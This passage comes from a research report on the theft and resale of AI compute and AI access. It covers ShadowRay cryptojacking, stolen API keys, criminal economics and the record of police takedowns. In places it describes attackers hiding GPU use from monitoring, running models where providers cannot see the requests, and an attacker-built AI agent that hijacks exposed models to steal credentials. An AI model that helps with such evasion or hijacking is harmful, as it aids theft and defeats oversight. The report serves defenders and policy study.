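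A different group began a second wave, possibly as early as September 2024. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how the group looked for clusters with A100s, an expensive Nvidia GPU made for data centres. It used only about 60% of a cluster's processing power and hid its GPU use from Ray's own monitoring. After the code-hosting site GitLab deleted the group's account on 5 November 2025, the group moved to GitHub within days. GitHub removed the group's files on 17 November, and the group opened a new collection there the same day.

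Several groups were fighting over the same clusters. The intruders shut down rival miners, blocked their connections and sometimes stopped the owner's own programs. Much of this competition was over ordinary processors, so the campaign was only partly a theft of GPU time. The mining pool, a service that combines many miners' work and divides the income, showed regular payouts to the group, but Lumelsky and Elbaz do not say how large the payouts were.

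They also counted more than 230,000 Ray servers that strangers could reach over the internet. Only some were vulnerable or already compromised, and others were researchers' decoys, so this figure, like the counts of exposed OpenClaw agents, is not a count of victims.

Besides mining, intruders could profit from these clusters by stealing data. Wiz's *Cryptomining campaign exploiting exposed Ray AI infrastructure* reports that the intruders copied cloud credentials, source code, datasets and proprietary AI models. A stolen model can be worth far more than the GPU it ran on. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a healthcare case Google investigated, in which attackers took drug research and a proprietary model and threatened to publish both unless the victim paid.

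### Running AI models on stolen machines

Intruders have more recently used stolen processing power for AI. SiliconANGLE reports that in April 2026 an attacker used an exposed access token from GitHub to create high-performance GPU machines at a victim's expense. This is probably the intrusion described at the beginning of this report, in which the attacker applied for a larger GPU allowance. According to Mitchell, the attacker also switched on the cloud company's paid AI services. A single cloud login can therefore give a thief access to both commercial AI models and processing power.

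Google also suspects that UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, ran open-weight models inside clouds it had broken into. The group may have done this more to avoid oversight than to save money. Commercial AI providers can monitor requests and close accounts, but they can't see requests to a model running on a victim's machine.

UNC6508 targets academic, medical and military research organisations in North America. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, notes that these organisations already use a lot of computing power, so extra AI work may not stand out. In earlier spying operations, the group stayed in some research networks for more than a year, but Google has not said that UNC6508 ran models on hijacked machines for that long.

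Companies that have just installed AI systems may be good hiding places for the same reason. Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, warned in the interview reported by 龙 that such a company may regard a sudden jump in computing use as normal.

Some thieves don't need to install a model because the victim already runs one. Sysdig found that attackers first targeted paid AI services, then moved on to companies' self-hosted models. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that attackers built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. These attackers used stolen AI to steal more computing power, with no sale involved.

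### What one stolen GPU can earn

A thief's income from a hijacked GPU depends on what the GPU is doing. Lumelsky and Elbaz call GPU cryptojacking "a goldmine" because an A100 costs $3 to $4 an hour on cloud platforms, but that is what the victim pays.

The following calculation uses one H100, a newer Nvidia data-centre GPU. In mid-October 2026 its rental price was $2.74 an hour in an index of actual rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Asking prices can differ noticeably from what customers pay, even in a lawful market. The calculation uses $2.74.

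The calculation assumes that mining on an H100 earns 25 cents an hour. Rental prices suggest a rough upper limit for mining income. On 14 November the cheapest A100 of one common type on the rental marketplace Vast.ai cost $0.534 an hour, 99% more than a week earlier, according to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*. The earlier price was therefore about 27 cents. If mining on an A100 had earned much more than that, somebody could have rented the card and mined with it at an easy profit. The limit is rough because it relies on one listing and the card's owner may have banned mining. The H100 is faster than the A100, but the calculation uses a slightly lower figure because 27 cents is an upper limit, not a typical income.

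The income from selling AI answers depends on four more assumptions:

- The thief runs a medium-sized open-weight model that fits on one GPU.
- At full load, the GPU handles 2,000 tokens a second, or 7.2 million an hour.
- Lawful services charge $0.50 per million tokens for this model, and the thief charges half.
- Customers keep the GPU busy half the time.

The thief would earn $1.80 an hour at full load (7.2 × $0.25) and $0.90 at half load. The table also shows the income from renting out the stolen GPU itself, again at half the lawful price and for half the time.

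| Use of one H100 | Income per hour | Income per day |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful rental, always occupied | $2.74 | $65.76 |
| Stolen GPU, selling AI answers | $0.90 | $21.60 |
| Stolen GPU, rented to other people | $0.69 | $16.44 |
| Stolen GPU, mining | $0.25 | $6.00 |

On these assumptions, selling answers brings in the most money, more than three times the income from mining. It stays ahead as long as customers keep the GPU busy at least 14% of the time, or about three hours and twenty minutes a day.

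The result depends heavily on the price. The reseller that Bitsight found was charging only $0.053 per million tokens of input text for GLM. At that price, the GPU in this example would earn 19 cents an hour, less than the assumed income from mining. (The real figure might be higher, because a GPU reads text faster than it writes it.)

A thief who needs the processing power gains more by using it than from any of these options. Someone who would otherwise have rented an H100 at the legitimate market price saves $65.76 a day and does not have to find a customer. This helps explain why an espionage group would run its own models on hijacked machines.

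All these sums are small. A machine with eight H100s would earn $48 a day from mining or about $173 a day from selling answers. It would take almost six days of selling answers to make $1,000, the median asking price for access to a company in two of the forum surveys described earlier. A thief who has broken into a company with one such machine might earn more, with less effort, by selling that access.

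Newer GPUs are more valuable. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the price of Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, about three and a half times the October price of an H100. A stolen B200 rented out at half that price, half the time, would bring in an average of $2.38 an hour.

A stolen AI key can still give access to far more computing than most stolen GPUs. Thieves used METR's key at an average rate of about $1,200 an hour, enough to rent nearly 440 H100s. An intruder would need to run about 1,500 H100s for a day to run up the $100,000 in daily charges that Google saw in some LLMjacking cases. That fits Google's description, quoted by The Hacker News, of cryptojacking as a more gradual drain. Google Cloud also warns customers that mining can raise their costs rapidly, and both descriptions are reasonable because the speed depends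 on how many machines the intruder controls.

### What makes stolen GPU time hard to resell

Customers may use a stolen GPU less than the assumed half of the time. To attract any, the seller has to charge less than lawful rental companies, some of which already charge very little. Half the price of that $0.534 A100 is about 27 cents an hour. If mining earns close to that much, the thief gains nothing by looking for customers.

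Setting up a rental service also takes time, because the seller has to prepare the machine, give the customer a way to connect, arrange payment and deal with faults. In the Singapore intrusion described earlier, the unusually large machine ran for about nine hours. If preparation took three of those hours, and customers then used the GPU half the time, an H100 would earn about $4 from rental. Mining for the full nine hours would earn $2.25 with almost no effort. A thief with hundreds of GPUs might think the difference worthwhile, but one with eight would make only about $15 more by renting than by mining.

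Cloud companies also set a quota on how many GPUs each customer may use. The quota is often low or zero for customers who have never used expensive GPUs. An intruder can ask for a higher one, as the one in Google's case did, but the request may attract attention. Security software can also detect new GPU machines. Datadog's *Anomalous number of Google Cloud Compute GPU virtual machines created* describes a rule that raises an alert when somebody creates an unusual number of them.

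Hijacking an existing cluster avoids the quota problem, but other criminals may be using the same cluster. If a seller had rented out time on one of the ShadowRay clusters, a rival gang could have shut down the customer's job halfway through. The owner could also notice the intrusion and disconnect the machines. Either way, the customer would lose any work not yet copied elsewhere and could not realistically ask the cloud company for a refund.

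Customers also have to trust the seller with their data. A seller with full control of the rented machine can usually read what the customer puts on it, including a private model or a list of stolen passwords. The real owner's investigators may later find these files too. Lawful rental from a stranger carries some of these risks, but the stranger usually has an account and a reputation to protect.

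These problems matter less to buyers who don't want to leave a payment record or whom lawful companies would refuse. Such buyers might pay more than the lowest lawful price. UNC6508's suspected activity suggests that some attackers value privacy, but the group broke into the machines it used rather than renting them from another criminal.

### Why training is harder than short jobs

Training a large model from scratch can occupy hundreds or thousands of GPUs for weeks. The GPUs constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections. If one fails, the others usually have to stop and restart from the last saved copy. A thief therefore can't simply combine a few GPUs from each of a hundred victims.

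Suppose a training run needs 512 linked H100s for three weeks. At $2.74 an hour each, this would cost the victim about $34,000 a day and $707,000 in total. That isn't much more than METR lost through one stolen key in a similar time, so a large bill doesn't necessarily end the theft quickly. The thief's harder problem is finding a victim with 512 suitable idle GPUs, or a quota large enough to create them.

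The thief would also have to keep control for the whole three weeks. If the chance of losing access were 5% a day, the chance of still having it after 21 days would be 34% (0.95²¹). If the run needed GPUs from four victims, each with the same independent risk, the chance of keeping all four would be just over 1%. Saving copies of the model regularly would preserve most of the work, but the thief would need another large cluster to continue.

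Making small changes to an existing model is much easier and may take only a few hours on one machine. Inference also divides into short jobs, because each request is separate. If a machine disappears, its customers lose a few answers and can resend those requests to another machine.

Password cracking is similar. Each GPU tries a different set of guesses, and if one is lost, another only has to repeat its share. Stolen GPUs are therefore better suited to inference and password cracking than to training, even if the thief has many of them. Scoop's *Attackers Turn To AI Services And Cloud Infrastructure As Cyber Threats Evolve* lists password cracking as something attackers might do with hijacked AI systems, but does not describe a case.

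### Login, processing time or output

There is good evidence that thieves steal processing power and use it themselves. The evidence that they sell it is weak and mostly concerns logins.

TRIPLESTRENGTH provides the closest thing to direct evidence. Google's investigators saw accounts linked to the group routinely use Telegram to advertise access to servers, including some at six named cloud and hosting companies. The group's own systems showed that it had credentials for three of the six. But Google gives no prices, identifies no buyers and does not mention GPUs when describing the advertisements. Buyers might have wanted the access to mine cryptocurrency, send spam or demand a ransom.

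In the Singapore case, too, somebody had offered a login for sale. If the intruder bought it, the sale took place before the large machine existed, and the seller did not need to know anything about GPUs.

Selling the login also means the thief doesn't have to keep anything running. The buyer deals with quotas and detection, and can decide whether to create GPU machines, switch on paid AI models or steal data. A login that can create GPU machines may sell for more than an ordinary one, but none of the price studies described earlier lists such logins separately.

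Selling processing time would require more ongoing work. A thief might be able to list a stolen machine on an open rental marketplace, where people offer their own machines to strangers, and pass it off as their own. The customer would then have no reason to suspect a crime. Investigators did not report this in any of the intrusions described here.

Some thieves may sell only the output of models they run on stolen GPUs. A relay could send requests to an open-weight model on a stolen GPU as easily as to a commercial provider. The storefront that tested Pillar Security's decoy may have been looking for machines to use this way. Stolen GPUs could also explain very cheap access to GLM, but promotional credit or a seller who substitutes a smaller model could explain it equally well.

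Of the three, logins are the most likely to be sold, because criminals already trade them for many other purposes. Output is the next most likely, because relays have customers and can switch between sources of answers. A separate trade in stolen GPU hours is the least likely while lawful rental stays cheap. It would become more attractive if high-end GPUs became scarce or rental companies checked customers more strictly.

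## What takedowns of established criminal markets achieved

Police and courts have acted against most of the older criminal trades, some of them several times. The results are the best available guide to how a trade in stolen AI access might respond to similar pressure. Official announcements are of limited help because they mostly count seized servers and web addresses (domains), and the size of a seizure doesn't reliably indicate how much crime falls afterwards.

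### How to measure the effect of a takedown

To measure the effect of a police action, researchers usually take a weekly count, such as the number of attacks, from long before the action to long after it. They fit a statistical model to estimate what the count would have been without the action, given the trend and the time of year, and compare this estimate with the actual count. The time of year matters because demand for some criminal services follows school holidays, and police often act just before Christmas.

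Another method is to compare the services that police closed with similar ones they left alone. This can be badly misleading if customers move from the closed services to the others, which is called displacement. Suppose each group carried out 1,000 attacks a week before the takedown, and afterwards the closed services carried out 200 and the others 1,500. Attacks by the closed services fell 80%, but total attacks fell only 15% because most of the lost business moved to the other services. A researcher who treated those services as a neutral comparison would conclude that the takedown had cut attacks by more than 80%. Countries that the action did not reach make a better comparison.

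Whether a takedown appears to have worked also depends on what is measured. Websites tend to recover first, because a new domain is cheap. Attacks and payments reflect the harm more directly but are harder to observe. A lasting rise in prices would suggest that the goods had become scarce. In *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, Smeets, MacColl and colleagues propose judging an action by its severity, its scope, how long its effect lasts, how easily criminals can reverse it, and the signal it sends. They also separate effects on one group from effects on the whole criminal economy, a distinction that explains much of the disagreement about whether takedowns work.

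### Attack-for-hire services, 2016 to 2019

The strongest evidence is about takedowns of the attack-for-hire services described earlier, also called booters. Like AI relays, booters sell cheap subscriptions to the public through websites that are easy to replace, and in both markets larger services supply smaller ones.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used two sets of data. The first came from decoy machines, which revealed victims' addresses when attackers tried to use the machines to multiply their traffic. The second was the running totals that the services published on their websites, which the researchers collected every week from at least 75% of active services. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, so the researchers tested the totals for signs of invented numbers and found few. The figures from both sources also fell at the same times.

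The researchers found five unusual drops in attacks between June 2016 and April 2019, each close to a known event. The last column of the table multiplies the size of each drop by its length in weeks. For example, a 30% drop lasting 13 weeks prevented as many attacks as normally occur in 3.9 weeks.

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration | Normal weeks of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its attack-for-hire section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
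| Sentencing in the vDOS case, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police close Webstresser, the largest service, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

Broad actions did much better than closing a single service, even the largest. The longest effect came from a forum owner's decision rather than a seizure. After a telephone call with an FBI agent, the owner of HackForums, a big English-language hacking forum, removed the section where services advertised and customers compared them. Some of the trade moved to a new forum, but it had fewer than 800 members when it closed 18 months later.

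Collier and colleagues looked for drops in attacks first and then for events that might explain them, so they may have given some events too much credit. They are cautious about attributing a drop to the Mirai sentencing, because other things were disrupting the market that autumn and court cases had no consistent effect. Differences between countries strengthen the evidence that the FBI seizures reduced attacks. Attacks on American targets fell 49%, while those on French targets did not change significantly, possibly because French customers used French-language services. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled. The researchers attribute this to revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

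The clearest comparison comes from an advertising campaign rather than a takedown. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) paid for Google advertisements, shown only in Britain, warning people who searched for DDoS-for-hire services that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while those on American targets kept rising as before. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Growth resumed soon after it ended, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe later had mixed results.

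Before the 2018 seizures, three large services competed with many small ones. The FBI closed two of the three, and the third ended up with about 60% of the attacks. Not all customers of the closed services switched at first, because the small services could not cope with the sudden rush. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), a separate study of the same seizures, found that one seized service recovered quickly. The service had registered a spare domain six months earlier, and within three days that domain was among the million most visited websites. Customers could still log in with their old passwords.

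### The larger seizures of 2022 and 2023

Police tried again on a larger scale on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest attack-for-hire services, about half of those then operating. American prosecutors charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. A second wave of seizures on 5 May 2023 took 13 domains from 11 services, nine of which had lost a domain in the first wave. The NCA also ran fake attack-for-hire sites that warned anyone who tried to register.

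Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) had unusually good access for *Assessing the Aftermath*. They had helped police choose the targets, and they ran the page that the seized domains led to, so they could count its visitors.

Of the 48 services hit in the first wave of takedowns, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 services hit in the second wave came back, typically within two days. Most of their customers did not return: the seized sites had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, and the replacements for the first wave settled at around 5,000. A new domain cost the operators very little, so the takedowns hurt them mainly by driving away customers. A few operators gave up entirely. One advertised the service's source code for sale, and another looked for freelance programming work.

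Even so, the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues examined data from two decoy networks (Hopscotch and AmpPot), alerts from customers of the network-security company NETSCOUT, and the services' own totals. The table gives the effects their model implies. For example, a coefficient of −0.5 means attacks were 61% (e^−0.5) of the expected number, a fall of 39%. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain them.

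| Source | First wave, December 2022 | Second wave, May 2023 | Christmas 2021, with no takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | −39% | (+27%) | −37% |
| AmpPot decoys | −43% | (−33%) | (+24%) |
| NETSCOUT, attack types typical of these services | −16% | (+3%) | −18% |
| Services' own totals | −13% | (0%) | (−9%) |

The last column shows that in two of the four sources, attacks fell about as much at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, as they did a year later. The data cover only two Christmases, so it is hard for the model to separate the effect of the takedown from that of the holiday. Vu and colleagues accept that their estimate may be an upper limit. They still think the takedown had an effect, because the 2022 drop is consistent across all four sources and the 2021 drop is not.

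They describe the second wave's impact as minimal, and three of the sources support this. AmpPot is less clear, with a best estimate of a 33% fall and a plausible range from a 58% fall to a 9% rise, so a moderate effect is quite possible. The second wave was also much smaller than the first, and the operators it hit had already shown they would not quit.

Visits to the seized services and their replacements fell sharply, but attacks returned to their old level, which suggests that customers moved elsewhere. About a quarter of the internet addresses that reached the seized sites tried more than one of them, so many customers already knew of alternatives. The two largest services, which reported over half of all attacks, survived both waves of takedowns but didn't grow much. Most of the recovery came from new small services, and customers may also have turned to other kinds of attack.

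The seizures also interrupted the wholesale trade. Some of the seized services sold attacks to smaller sites automatically, and ten of them received 97% of these automated requests. Requests fell from about 1,400 a day to fewer than 300 within a week. One buyer, probably a reseller, kept sending hundreds of requests a day for weeks to a service that no longer worked, apparently without noticing.

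If each wave reduced attacks by 30% for six weeks, one wave a year would prevent about 3.5% of the year's attacks (0.3 × 6 ÷ 52). Keeping attacks down all year would take almost nine waves, and results from May 2023 suggest that they might not all work equally well. Police can still benefit from a short effect by timing a wave for the busiest weeks. Vu and colleagues write that the 2018 effect also lasted about six weeks, while Collier and colleagues put it at ten, but neither figure changes this conclusion much.

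### Malware and botnets

Evidence on malware takedowns is weaker because it consists mainly of security companies' observations of their own customers, with no model of what would have happened without the takedowns.

Emotet spread by e-mail and installed other criminals' malware on the computers it infected. Police in several countries took over its servers in January 2021 and raided alleged members of the group behind it in Ukraine. In April they took the unusually thorough step of using their control of the network to delete the malware from infected computers. Emotet returned in November, when the operators of another botnet, Trickbot, which supplied Conti with access, installed a new version of Emotet on computers they already controlled. Within months it was again spreading widely.

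Since 2024, police in Europe and North America have acted against this kind of malware in phases, under the name Operation Endgame.

| Phase | Main targets | Servers | Domains | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, SmokeLoader, Bumblebee, Trickbot | Over 100 | Over 2,000 | 4 |
| May 2025 | Bumblebee, Latrodectus, Qakbot, HijackLoader, DanaBot, Trickbot, WarmCookie | About 300 | About 650 | Warrants for 20 people |
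| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | Over 1,000 | 20 | 1 |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | 326 | 142 | Not given |
| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 | 257 | Not given |

The targets for May 2025 come from *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025). The figures for 2026 come from *Operation Endgame continues* (Eurojust, 2026) and *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026). Bumblebee, Trickbot and StealC were each targeted twice, so the first attempt did not eliminate them. *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (ThaiCERT, 2025) reports that DanaBot returned six months after police dismantled it, with new servers hidden behind the Tor anonymity network.

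Police have evidently learned from such comebacks. After hitting the infostealer StealC in June 2026, they watched continuously for new servers. The Dutch police report in *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) that 102 servers are now offline, 80 of them through Dutch action. Otto presents the 102 as part of the November operation, but the Dutch wording suggests a running total since June. If so, police were removing about five servers a week. Such steady removal may work better than a single raid, but it is too early to tell.

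Endgame has also helped victims directly. Politie's *Operation Endgame* reports that in June police recovered more than 24 million logins stolen from 384,000 computers, and that people can check whether theirs are among them. Changing a stolen password makes every copy worthless to buyers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* reports that the same phase led to €41 million in cryptocurrency being frozen. Otto adds that in November police cleaned 681 hacked websites that had been spreading Gootloader, which American authorities blame for $28.8 million in losses since 2018.

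The best evidence on displacement comes from the infostealer Lumma, which infected almost 400,000 Windows computers in the two months before May 2025. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft and police in several countries then seized or blocked 2,300 of its domains and took control of the panel its customers used. Trend Micro found that the number of Trend Micro customers' accounts that Lumma targeted fell only slightly in May and was back to normal by July.

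That autumn, somebody published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members. Activity dropped markedly, and Trend Micro found that many customers had moved to two competitors, Vidar and StealC. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) also describes Vidar as filling the gap. Lumma's activity began to rise again in the week of 20 October. *LummaStealer activity spikes post-law enforcement disruption* (Paganini, 2026) reports that by February 2026, nine months after the takedown, the security company Bitdefender considered Lumma to have recovered. The loss of anonymity apparently did more damage than the loss of 2,300 domains, although customers may have been reacting to both.

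Botnets pose a further problem because seizing their servers leaves the devices infected. In March 2026 the FBI disrupted several botnets that together included more than three million devices. Randolph Barr of the security company Cequence told Security Boulevard (*DOJ Disrupts Botnets, But DDoS Threats Remain, Security Pros Warn*, 2026) that "the devices and business model remain" and expected the botnets to be rebuilt. Vu and colleagues note that millions of computers were still infected with the Conficker botnet years after security experts had cut it off from its operators.

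### LockBit

LockBit was the largest ransomware group, responsible for 25% to 33% of all ransomware attacks in 2023 by Trend Micro's estimate. On 20 February 2024, a police coalition led by the NCA took over its systems in Operation Cronos. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, lists the results as 34 servers, 14,000 accounts, 200 cryptocurrency accounts, 1,000 keys for unlocking victims' files and two arrests.

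Police also set out to embarrass the group. They used LockBit's website, where it had published victims' data, to release what they had learned about the group. The NCA announced that LockBit had kept data from victims who had paid to have it deleted. In May, police named the administrator as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and governments imposed sanctions on him. Computer Weekly describes further indictments and arrests during the rest of 2024.

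LockBit was back online within a week of Operation Cronos but did not recover its business. Castaño and colleagues cite a Chainalysis estimate that its revenue fell by almost 80%. Its leaked database shows that a year after the takedown it was selling cheap memberships to beginners.

Gray and colleagues used that database to compare the share of compromised victims who paid before and after Cronos. It was 54.1% before, according to the NCA, and 11.5% between December 2024 and April 2025. The fall is probably real, but its size is doubtful. The 11.5% matches 18 payments out of 156 copies of the ransomware that affiliates prepared for named companies, and some of those copies may never have reached their target, whereas the NCA may have counted only successful attacks. LockBit's administrator also dismissed the leaked system as an insignificant part of the operation, though he had good reason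 to play it down.

Several things could have discouraged victims from paying. They had learned that LockBit might keep their data anyway, and the sanctions made paying Khoroshev legally risky. The group's new affiliates may also have been less skilled, or have chosen victims with less to lose. All of these can be traced to Cronos, but they work in different ways, so seizing servers alone can't be expected to have the same result.

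Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues compare five types of police action using the victims that ransomware groups name on their websites. This measure covers many groups, but it can mislead. After Cronos, LockBit filled its site with old victims and material taken from other groups, so a simple count would have exaggerated its recovery.

### Marketplaces and forums

Published evidence on marketplaces and forums consists mostly of the dates on which they closed and reopened.

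| Target | Police action | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Market | April 2023: FBI seized its web domains; police in 17 countries arrested about 120 people, mostly users | Its dark-web site stayed up, but the operators put the business up for sale within three months |
| BreachForums | March 2023: FBI arrested the founder. May 2024: FBI seized the successor. June 2025: French police arrested suspected administrators | Reopened after three months, then after about two weeks; sellers were still advertising there in February 2026 |
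| XSS | July 2025: police arrested the suspected administrator in Kyiv and seized the domain | Back at other addresses within days; some former moderators started a rival forum |
| RAMP | January 2026: FBI seized its web and dark-web addresses | The administrator said he would not rebuild it |

The takedown ended Genesis as an important market, but criminals could still buy infostealer data from other log shops and on Telegram. This outcome only partly supports Nurmi and colleagues' advice to concentrate on wholesale markets. Police also pursued the site's users, so buyers of stolen logins could no longer assume that only sellers were at risk.

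XSS kept its name and much of its content but lost a good deal of trust, because members could not know whether the old staff or the police were running the reopened forum. Such suspicion is reasonable, since Dutch police secretly ran the drug market Hansa for several weeks in 2017 while customers flocked to it from AlphaBay, which the FBI had just closed. The NCA used the same tactic when it set up attack-for-hire sites. These attracted only about 7,000 visits in two months, but the Cambridge researchers argue in *Taking Down Booters*, on their blog Light Blue Touchpaper, that the sites' larger purpose was "undermining trust in the market".

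Losing RAMP may have hurt access brokers the most, because about two-fifths of the public offers that Rapid7 found in late 2025 were posted there. Brokers had been moving towards private deals for years, and the closures of XSS and RAMP may have contributed to that move in 2026.

Arrests and lost trust do not always end a forum. BreachForums has survived both several times. One possible reason is that many users went there to show off or to trade cheap stolen data, and had less at stake than a broker selling access to a company.

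### Does crime simply move elsewhere?

Much of the evidence suggests that criminal activity recovers or moves elsewhere after a takedown. Attack numbers recovered within weeks, Lumma's customers moved to its competitors, and ransomware affiliates can take their skills to another group. Collier and colleagues also cite a study of Operation Onymous, a 2014 police action against several online drug markets, which reduced the number of active dealers for about two months but had no visible long-term effect.

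Prices also show no sign that repeated takedowns made stolen access scarce. A shortage should have raised prices, but Darkweb IQ's average price for access to a company fell by about 69% over a period that included the actions against Genesis, Lumma and XSS and the first three phases of Endgame. This average is imperfect, and it might have fallen further without the takedowns.

The opposing view is that repeated police action makes business harder for criminals and leads them to distrust each other. A seller whose forum disappears may lose years of reputation, and buyers then find it harder to tell that seller from a cheat. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* describes growing paranoia among Russian-speaking criminals and groups that are splitting up their operations to avoid surveillance. But it attributes part of this to pressure from the Russian state, so Western police action does not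 account for all of it.

Repeated takedowns do not necessarily have a growing effect. The second wave of seizures of attack-for-hire services achieved less than the first, apparently because the people who were easily frightened had already left. Vu and colleagues, however, report a cumulative change in attitudes: forum users became more likely to expect arrest and less likely to believe that the services are legal. Their evidence is a small number of posts on a forum whose members were already losing interest in such attacks.

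The two views are compatible if they apply to different things. A takedown can ruin a particular business, as it ruined LockBit, while most of the crime continues under other names. How badly a business suffers seems to depend on what its customers value. An infostealer's customers mainly want software that works, and its developers can restore that in weeks. A ransomware affiliate has to trust the operator with a share of a large ransom and with evidence that could lead to prison. Police who expose the operator damage something that new servers cannot replace. (Lumma's trouble after its members' exposure suggests that even software sellers need some of this trust.)

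Criminals displaced by a takedown also have to find a new supplier, pay again for subscriptions they have lost, and risk dealing with a cheat or a police officer, none of which shows up in a count of attacks. These problems mostly affect newcomers, because experienced criminals already have private contacts. Over several years this could reduce the number of new criminals, as the British advertisements seem to have done for a few months, but none of the studies follows people for long enough to show it.

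### What falling ransom payments show

Ransom payments fell by about 19% in 2024, the year of Operation Cronos, from $1.1 billion to $892 million. This is weak evidence that the police operation reduced payments, because the total had changed by more in each of the two previous years, falling by 42% in 2022 and nearly doubling in 2023. The consultancy S-RM (2025) wrote that a year after Cronos it was easy to wonder whether such high-profile actions had made a significant difference.

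A rough calculation shows how much of the fall in ransom payments LockBit's decline could explain. Suppose its affiliates collected 10% of all ransoms in 2023, or $110 million. If that income fell by 80% and no affiliate earned anything elsewhere, the loss would be $88 million, about 42% of the year's total decline of $208 million. If affiliates replaced half of their lost income by joining other groups, LockBit's decline would account for only 21%.

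Companies have also become better at restoring their files from backups, and more of them have learned that paying does not guarantee secrecy. Police helped show this by revealing that LockBit kept data from victims who had paid. The effect of that disclosure on other groups' victims cannot be separated from the effect of everything else they had heard. The 2025 figures given earlier also show that attacks do not necessarily fall when a smaller share of victims pays.

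Police had their clearest success when they gave victims a way to avoid paying. The FBI spent about seven months inside the Hive ransomware group's systems before shutting it down in January 2023, and secretly gave more than 300 victims the keys to unlock their files. It estimated that this spared them $130 million in ransom demands. The true saving was smaller, because some victims would have refused to pay or negotiated a lower sum. But they all recovered their files without paying a ransom, whatever Hive's affiliates did next.

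## What has been done against the trade in stolen AI access

The main legal action against people accused of reselling stolen AI access is a civil lawsuit that Microsoft filed in December 2024. Most other countermeasures are up to the AI providers, which can cancel a key or close an account without going to court.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that somebody was using its customers' API keys to generate images that it prohibits. The keys were for Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the thieves had taken keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft says in the complaint that it does not know exactly how they got all of the keys. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*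 (2025) says that the group collected exposed credentials from public sources.

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Sues Group for Creating Tools to Bypass Azure AI Security* (2025) reports that three of them allegedly built the service and seven allegedly used it. The court kept the case secret until January 2025 and meanwhile let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on.

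Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools, which included a relay that sent customers' requests to Microsoft with stolen keys. Providers adapted the tools and supplied them to customers, often at several levels of service and price. Users made images with them, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The roles overlapped. Microsoft's chart lists a person known as Fiz as a provider, but the complaint says Fiz also controlled the source code of the image tool. Three of the users do not seem to have made anything Microsoft prohibits, so they may just have wanted cheap or free AI.

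On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia (Fiz) of Iran, Alan Krysiak of Britain, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified one person in Illinois and another in Florida, but did not name them, to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. For the same reason it dropped its claims against the person in Illinois, while keeping the right to sue again. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and elsewhere.

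The case provides earlier evidence of resale than the 2026 investigations do, and Microsoft could match the relay's requests to particular customers' keys. But the allegations contain little information about the size of the business. An e-mail to Microsoft's lawyers described a relay with more than 3,500 users and a Discord server that sold Azure keys. Microsoft suspects that several such e-mails came from members of the group who wanted to blame each other, so the figure is weak evidence.

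The infighting suggests that the lawsuit damaged trust within the group, much as exposing Lumma's alleged members damaged trust among its customers. Some participants also published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. These reactions show that the case worried people, but Microsoft has not published how many requests were made with stolen keys before and after the seizure.

So far, the case appears to have led only to the seizure and the naming of defendants. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases with entries up to June 2026, says the seizure cut off the group's income but mentions no judgment or arrest. It also reports prison sentences in Egypt and arrests in Nigeria in two cases about phishing services, so Microsoft would probably have mentioned similar results here.

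### Later legal action

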